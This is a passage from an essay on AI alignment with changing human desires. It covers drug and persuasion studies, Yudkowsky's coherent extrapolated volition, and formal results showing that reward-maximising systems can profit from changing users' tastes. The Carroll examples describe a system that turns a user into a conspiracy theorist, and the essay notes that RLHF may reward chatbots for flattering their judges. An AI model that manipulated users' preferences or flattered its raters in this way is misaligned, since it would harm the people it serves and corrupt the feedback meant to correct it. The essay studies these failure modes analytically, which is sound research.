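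A woman with the same disorder stopped smoking and lost weight after surgeons stimulated the same region. According to *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, it remained unclear whether the stimulation directly caused these changes.

### Drugs that weaken a craving

Few people will have electrodes implanted, but millions already take GLP-1 drugs, which may weaken cravings other than hunger. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, tested one such drug, semaglutide, on 48 adults who had a drinking problem. Half received weekly injections of the drug for nine weeks, and the other half received a placebo. Before the treatment and near its end, the researchers served participants their favorite drink in a laboratory, let them drink at their own pace for two hours and measured how much they drank.

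Among the 25 people with complete laboratory data, those on semaglutide drank less than those on placebo. In everyday life, the semaglutide group's weekly craving for alcohol fell more than the placebo group's, and they drank less on drinking days but did not drink on fewer days. Of the 13 participants who smoked, the six on semaglutide cut down on cigarettes more than the seven on placebo. The trial was small, and Hendershot and colleagues treated craving as an exploratory outcome, one that suggests ideas for later studies.

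The drug therefore seems to have changed a craving and some behavior. The trial did not measure final goals, and someone who goes to the bar as often as before but orders two beers instead of four may still want the company she always went for. But the trial excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to drink less, so the participants agreed to take a drug that weakened a desire they had not been trying to weaken. Maria, by contrast, already wishes that she did not want cigarettes.

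Trials of related drugs have had mixed results. In an earlier trial, 127 patients received exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks, and only 58 completed it. According to *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders*, the drug weakened the response to alcohol cues in brain areas involved in reward, but did not significantly reduce the number of heavy drinking days. A machine that inferred people's wants from their brain activity could easily have underestimated how much the patients on exenatide wanted to drink.

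A third drug, dulaglutide, did better. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* (2026) reports a secondary analysis in which people taking it were drinking about 29 percent less than the placebo group after 12 weeks. In May 2026, *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* counted only these three published randomized trials. A larger trial may give a clearer answer about craving, which was one of its main outcomes. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists it as a completed 24-week trial of semaglutide tablets with 135 participants.

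### Persuasion by conversation

A machine can also influence people just by talking to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed the proposal by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

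Compared with that group, elite debaters, four of them former world champions, moved people's ratings by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and their replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54. When the researchers made an AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

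This looks mostly like a change of belief. A woman who comes to support a policy after reading 37 claims about it has probably changed her mind about what the policy would do, and may still want low crime and good schools as much as before. Researchers could test for a change in final goals by telling participants afterwards which claims were false and seeing whether their ratings went back. The distinction would not help her much if a machine acted on her requests, since it could use false claims to get her to ask for something that did not serve her goals.

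In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behavior by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while a conversation with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. People who gave more probably cared about children already and became more confident that their money would help.

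The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants who had discussed policies rated them again. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people in the charity experiment had a new chance to donate after about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

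This supports the stability claim for a single conversation. But people may talk to a personal agent every day for years. If each conversation caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, 25 conversations would move someone by nearly 48 points. Nobody has tested this, and the effects would probably shrink with repetition. Other people's agents might also push in the opposite direction, as Hayek expected competing producers to do. Still, small changes are enough for Dearnaley's loop if they last and the machine then takes them as its new instructions.

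### People who can edit their own motives

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) goes beyond persuasion and drugs to consider people who can alter their own minds at will, an ability he calls autopotency. Machines in their world can do every useful job better than they can, which might bore them, but they could remove their capacity for boredom. Bostrom therefore separates feeling bored from whether a life is boring. A man who had edited himself to be fascinated forever by one television series would never feel bored, though we might still think he was missing a great deal.

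Such people would also have little reason to make an effort, since a machine could get them almost anything without it. Bostrom suggests that they could create purposes for themselves. A woman might give herself a strong desire to climb a mountain without help. A machine could carry her to the top, but that would not be what she wanted. Someone else could also give her a purpose, such as a friend who wanted a poem written by her and not by her machine.

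In these cases, people choose their wants for the kind of life that having them makes possible. The usual promise of the singularity is that machines will satisfy wants people already have, but the climber acquires a new want because she needs it to find a hard climb satisfying. The stability claim would be false of her, and she might be very happy that her wants had changed.

She would still need some basis for choosing the mountain over the television series. Bostrom thinks that a good life in such a world could include pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, artificial purposes of this kind, and ties to other people and to traditions. People today already value all of these, which is partly why his suggestions are appealing, and readers with other values might have made different ones. The situation resembles the one Lewis described, although Bostrom's people are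 mostly redesigning themselves rather than their descendants.

In one story in the book, a rich man leaves his fortune for the benefit of a portable heater. The heater wants nothing, so his trustees cannot find out what would be good for it, and they eventually decide to give it a mind. What it wants after that will depend on their choices. Maria would be better placed, because she would have wants of her own to guide her first edit to herself. But by her fiftieth edit, she would be deciding with the wants that resulted from the first forty-nine.

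## Whether desires that change can be a target for optimisation

If a machine has been helping Maria edit herself, an instruction to give her what she wants could refer to the wants she had before her first edit, the ones she has now, the ones she will have when the machine has finished, or the ones she would have if she understood what it was doing. The separateness claim obscures this choice because it rests on the assumption that her wants are already there to be identified. If the machine helps to produce them, someone has to decide which ones count.

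### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which he called their coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). His simplest example is a man named Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. A friend who knew this and gave him box A without telling him would not be helping him.

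CEV applies the same idea to everyone and to much harder questions. The machine first works out what each person would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster". Fred would know more if he could see into the boxes. Yudkowsky extends "thought faster" to include thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.

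The machine also takes into account who people would like to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so the machine does not count the killing as part of his volition. The machine then predicts how people would grow up "farther together", because someone who did all their thinking alone would miss what they could learn from others.

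Finally, the machine compares the results and acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It gives more weight to strong and settled wishes, so a clear objection from 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 percent. Where the future depends on decisions that people have not made yet, it leaves their options open. People's extrapolated wishes also govern the procedure and could replace it. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", whose purpose is to find out what arrangement people want.

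The machine uses three measures to judge how far to trust its conclusions. Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky thinks the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, the machine should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

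Under CEV, present wants are therefore the starting point but not final. Fred's present hopes determine which better Fred the machine imagines, and the programmers' first definition of "volition" determines how it imagines him. Yudkowsky writes, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He also noticed that the machine's conclusions would shape the future it was trying to predict, and he was still working out how to prevent an infinite regress.

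### The case for idealized wants

CEV is an ideal-preference, or full-information, theory. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and others held that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they were fully informed and reasoned well. In Railton's version, it depends on what the informed self would want for the actual person. This matters because the real Fred could use a note about what is in the boxes, which a Fred who can see through them would not need.

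In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend these theories as an approach to machine ethics, largely because present desires are a bad target. Like Chalmers, they warn that a machine told to satisfy people's desires might change the desires instead, and they give two reasons why this could be easier than building a utopia. First, each person's preferences contradict one another, so no world could satisfy them all. Second, satisfying one person often means frustrating another. A machine could avoid both problems by making everyone want only to lie on the ground.

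People are also bad at knowing what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then gave each man the photograph he had picked, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, for example because they liked the woman's smile. A machine that took such explanations as instructions would be acting on preferences that people had made up on the spot.

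Extrapolation could correct mistakes like these, and it would not freeze morality at the moment someone switched the machine on. Muehlhauser and Helm also hope that it would make people's desires more alike. If Johnny worships Jesus and Abir worships Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires might converge. Many people would dispute the assumption that neither exists. Even if it is right, two people who lose their beliefs need not end up with the same desires, since Johnny might devote himself to his family and Abir to politics.

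Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that each person may have a hidden utility function. The brain seems to have one system that evaluates the likely results of an action and a simpler one that repeats whatever worked before. If people choose inconsistently because the two compete, the first system might be consistent by itself, and researchers could perhaps extract a utility function from it. This would save part of the separateness claim, because each person would have definite wants that their behavior obscured. But Muehlhauser and Helm report that the brain continually adjusts the outputs of both systems as it learns, so an extracted utility function would describe the person as they were at the time.

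### The monk and the trader

Extrapolation works well for Fred because he lacks a single fact, and learning it would not change what he cares about. But most of what people would have to learn about how to live would change what they care about. Suppose Tomas, at 20, is equally drawn to joining a monastery and to trading shares. To find out what he would want if he knew both lives, a machine simulates him living each for ten years.

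A number between 0 and 1 can represent how much Tomas values quiet over excitement. It starts at 0.5. Life as a monk moves it halfway to 1, and life as a trader moves it halfway to 0. If Tomas is a monk first, the number rises to 0.75, and trading then lowers it to 0.375. If he is a trader first, it falls to 0.25, and the monastery then raises it to 0.625. He has lived both lives in either case, but he would now choose trading if he was a monk first and the monastery if he was a trader first.

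More experience does not settle the matter. If Tomas keeps alternating between the two lives, the number eventually swings between one third and two thirds forever. The average of the two orders is exactly 0.5, which is where he started. Real people may react differently, and ten years of silence might make the trading floor unbearable. But if the order makes any difference, there is more than one answer to what Tomas would want if he had tried both lives.

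Yudkowsky saw the difficulty of optimising for desires that change. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would even recognise them as himself. He also allows that starting from different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, or to nearly the same one.

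The philosopher David Sobel raised a related objection to full-information theories in 1994. To compare lives fairly, the informed self has to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what the rest of society offers. Someone who remembers many other ways of living cannot find out what that life is like for her. The machine could make its simulated person forget each life before starting the next, then restore all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that this would produce a single point of view from which to judge the lives. Tomas would remember loving silence as a monk and noise as a trader, and more information would not help him decide which memory to trust.

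Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, argued in 2021 that the problem is more general. People could idealize Tomas in many ways, by giving him more facts, more time, more intelligence or different teachers. These procedures will probably produce different results, and there may be nothing about Tomas as he is now that makes one of them right. Asking which procedure his ideal self would choose doesn't settle the question, because somebody would first have to choose the procedure that produces that self. Carlsmith concluded that people must partly decide what to value and cannot leave it all to an idealized version of themselves. Yudkowsky had come close to this view when he wrote that people would probably have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

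The best reply is that the machine doesn't need a single correct procedure if it acts only where many procedures agree. Both versions of Tomas would want to keep their sight, avoid torture and have some say in where they live. Where the two disagree, a machine that follows Yudkowsky's rules finds a large spread and leaves the choice to Tomas. This works well for preventing disasters and providing things that are useful in almost any life. It helps much less with questions such as whether Maria should make her next edit, where she might most want advice.

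The machine would also have to decide which procedures to compare. Including one that exposed Tomas to twenty years of propaganda would destroy almost any agreement among them. It is sensible to exclude that procedure, but what Tomas would want cannot be the only reason, because he might favor it after the propaganda.

### A reader who learns to like clips

Much simpler systems face the same choice between a person's earlier and later wants. AI researchers commonly model decisions with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in them, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward function change. The symbol θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which covers everything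 that affects how she scores things, including her beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one θ to another.

Suppose a reader scores every article at 5 and every short video clip at 2. Her first clip changes her tastes for good, and afterwards she scores clips at 8 and articles at 1. A system can show her one article or one clip at each of ten steps. If it shows only articles, her tastes never change and the total is 50. If it shows only clips, the total depends on which of her tastes the system uses:

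- By her tastes at each moment, it is 2 + 9 × 8 = 74.
- By her first tastes, it is 10 × 2 = 20.
- By her last tastes, it is 10 × 8 = 80.

A system that uses a user's tastes at each moment, or her last tastes, will show her clips and change her, while one that uses her first tastes will show her articles and leave her as she is. The designers of these systems could agree completely about how she will react to a clip and how she will feel about it afterwards, and disagree only about which tastes to use. That choice determines whether the system changes her.

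Comparing 74 with 50 also assumes that a point means the same to her before and after the change. If her later scores were half as large, at 4 for clips and 0.5 for articles, she would make the same choices after the change, so those choices can't show which scale is right. But the moment-by-moment total for clips would fall to 2 + 9 × 4 = 38, below the 50 for articles, and the system would show her articles.

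Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the moment-by-moment total for cases with two sets of tastes, where a certain action reliably and irreversibly changes the person from one to the other. If her average score after the change can exceed, by some margin, the best average she could have without it, then every optimal plan over a long enough period will change her. The reader's average would be 8 after the change and 5 without it. Clips and articles both total 10 over two steps, but over three steps clips total 18 and articles 15.

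In the paper's main example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes in them, he scores each further exposure at 100. He scores each step at 10 if he is left alone. Over three steps, converting him yields a total of 100 (−100 + 100 + 100) and leaving him alone yields 30, so the system converts him, even though he would have strongly objected beforehand.

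### Eight yardsticks

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria and find a flaw in each. The table applies these criteria to the reader, assuming that without the system she would keep reading articles and her tastes would stay the same.

| Yardstick | What the system maximizes | What it shows the reader | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Scores by her tastes at each moment | Clips | Often rewards changing people |
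| Final | Scores by her last tastes | Clips | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial | Scores by her first tastes | Articles | Can lock those tastes in |
| Natural shifts | Scores by the tastes she would have had without the system | Articles | Gives up on helping her tastes improve any further |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time scores, while leaving her tastes to develop as they would have anyway | Articles | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
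| Myopic | The score of the next step only | Articles | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged | Scores by one set of tastes that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Somebody has to pick the tastes |
| ParetoUD | An outcome no worse than having no system, by any tastes she could come to have | Articles | Often permits only inaction |

Using a person's initial judgments as the yardstick can do harm in some cases, though it looks safe in the reader's. Suppose Charlie approves of his own unhealthy thinking when he starts talking to a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that maximizes his first scores will encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Retraining it on his later opinions might not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is.

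A system can even change someone to satisfy his original desires. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. His assistant persuades him to become one, but he hates the life. If the assistant is optimising for his original ambition, it should still encourage him to continue.

The myopic standard fails for clickbait. A sensational headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the service less later, so a system that optimises only for the next click will use it. A system that optimises over a longer period would account for the lost trust, but it would also have more time to benefit from changing people's tastes. Designers therefore cannot avoid all harmful influence just by choosing the period over which a system optimises.

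ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight, and its result for the reader depends on what she would do without the system. If she would read articles anyway, a single clip lowers the total by her first tastes from 50 to 47, so the system can do nothing for her. If she would otherwise do something she scores at 0, ten articles and ten clips both pass. The articles are worth 50 by her first tastes and 10 by her later ones, while the clips are worth 20 and 80. Neither plan is better by both sets of tastes, so ParetoUD does not rank one above the other.

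Carroll and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a ninth yardstick would do better. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired but favors them once she has exercised. In the model, her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but Bob's system to leave him alone, and a rule that uses only the scores can't do both because it has to treat the two alike.

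Designers could respond by giving the system more information. In the model, people cannot directly score changes in their own tastes, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies, and a system with this information could distinguish the two cases. But these second-order desires can change too. Once the system has led Bob to believe in conspiracies, he may be delighted that it did.

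It is still technically possible to optimize for desires that change. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen how to score whole histories, they can turn the problem into an ordinary one with a fixed reward function by treating everything that has happened so far as part of the current situation. The proof doesn't help designers choose the scoring method.

The paper also does not prove that every yardstick must fail. Most of its criticisms rest on small invented cases in which the system already knows how people will change. Real systems would have to find this out, which would hardly make their task easier. The paper classes CEV as a privileged yardstick and calls it doubtful that anyone could ever observe a person in the ideal state of mind that CEV requires. It still ends with cautious optimism, because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a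 theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

Developers already use some of these yardsticks, at least roughly. A recommender system that learns to maximize clicks over time measures success by the user's tastes at the time of each click. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare answers after reading them, which resembles the final yardstick. A chatbot can then do well by winning over its judges, which Carroll and colleagues suggest may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

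### Standards in place of preferences

Some researchers conclude that preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes four common assumptions: that people act roughly as if they maximize a utility function, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

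To learn preferences from behavior, researchers often assume that the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to

exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. With *β* at 1, the reader from the earlier example would at first choose an article over a clip about 95 percent of the time. But someone who scored articles at −5 and clips at −2, and who tended to choose what she liked least, with *β* at −1, would behave in exactly the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not reliably rule out absurd ones like this. Researchers have to bring in assumptions about what people are like, and the choices themselves cannot supply them.

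Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. If so, a system that records only what the reader prefers misses why she prefers it. They propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A narrow tool would meet the criteria for its task, and a general assistant would try to be a good assistant. With many systems following different standards, no single machine would have to serve the combined preferences of humanity.

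This approach gives a different answer in the reader's case. If a news service is meant to keep people well informed, it should show her articles even if ten clips would total 800 by her later tastes. An entertainment service might show her clips. The approach also allows for good influence, which several of the eight yardsticks rule out. A literature teacher is supposed to change what her pupils enjoy, and people judge her by whether she taught well rather than by adding up her pupils' satisfaction before and after.

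*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* leaves open how a standard should change once a system is in use. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this problem. It points out that developers collect people's judgments at one time, and that the model keeps optimizing for them while its users and the world change. The judgments also come from paid or volunteer annotators, who mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, not what the eventual user would prefer. Updating the judgments more often would keep them current, but the new ones would come from people who had spent years using the model, so developers would face the same dilemma between drift and lock-in.

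### Thick models of value

Writing the standards down in ordinary language does not make them clear. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is told to be helpful and is asked for the answers to a take-home exam. It could be helpful by supplying the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

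Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use what they call thick models of value, which represent what people care about together with their reasons and how their values are related. Such a model limits what can count as a value, in one or more of four ways:

- It can restrict what a value is about, for example by excluding anything people want only as a means.
- It can require a link to real life, such as a community that actually follows the norm.
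- It can test whether a value holds up across many people and situations, as honesty tends to.
- It can accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an error in it.

The last of these is the most useful when wants change, because it can help tell growth from drift. Suppose the reader now prefers clips. Her new taste may correct the old one if she says that the articles had been frightening her with misleading statistics, but not if she can say only that she enjoys clips more. Edelman and colleagues would apply the same test to whole societies. A list of people's preferences before and after they rejected slavery shows only that they changed their minds, while a thick model could also represent the principles that justified the change.

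The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues designed. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to in deciding a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people began by saying that she should not have one because of the Bible, then went on to talk about whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. A computer combines these judgments into a graph and finds the values that participants consider wisest.

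In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people who disagree about abortion can accept a common procedure, but weaker evidence that the interviews found values people already had, since the interviewer may have suggested some of them. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell a person's own preferences from suggestions they simply accepted. They also describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

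### Where the standards would come from

Edelman and colleagues object that theories such as CEV cannot extrapolate a person's preferences under "full information" without someone deciding what counts as full information, which preferences alone do not settle. This objection also applies to their own proposal, because thick models need similar decisions. Edelman and colleagues give acquiring wealth as an example of a merely instrumental aim, which one version of their approach would exclude. The monk in Tomas would probably agree. The trader might answer that he loves getting rich for its own sake, and that excluding it favours the monk's values over his own.

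Edelman and colleagues reply that a thick model works like a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without telling them what to say. This is fair up to a point, since the model leaves people free to value family, art, God or adventure. But a grammar does not usually stop people from stating a particular opinion, and a rule that excludes wealth as a value may stop the trader from stating one. Their better reply is that research on preferences alone also depends on outside judgments, because nobody can ask a person about every possible pair of outcomes and the researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking. If every method depends on such judgments, stating them openly is an advantage because people can then dispute them.

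Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected agree on the standards, which leaves open when they should do so. Hardly any Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, but nearly all did by 2021. If they had negotiated a standard for matchmaking services in 1958, it would have been very different from one negotiated in 2021. Most people now would choose the later standard, and they can give good reasons for it. They would have less reason to trust it if the matchmaking services themselves had caused most of the change in opinion.

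The same thing could happen with the news service. In thirty years, the people who review its standard might all have grown up watching clips. They could still read why an earlier group had preferred articles, and they might find the reasons convincing. The reader's scores of 5 and 2 would not include those reasons. But if they asked an AI to summarize the reasons, the AI's developers would already have had to decide what counts as a fair summary.
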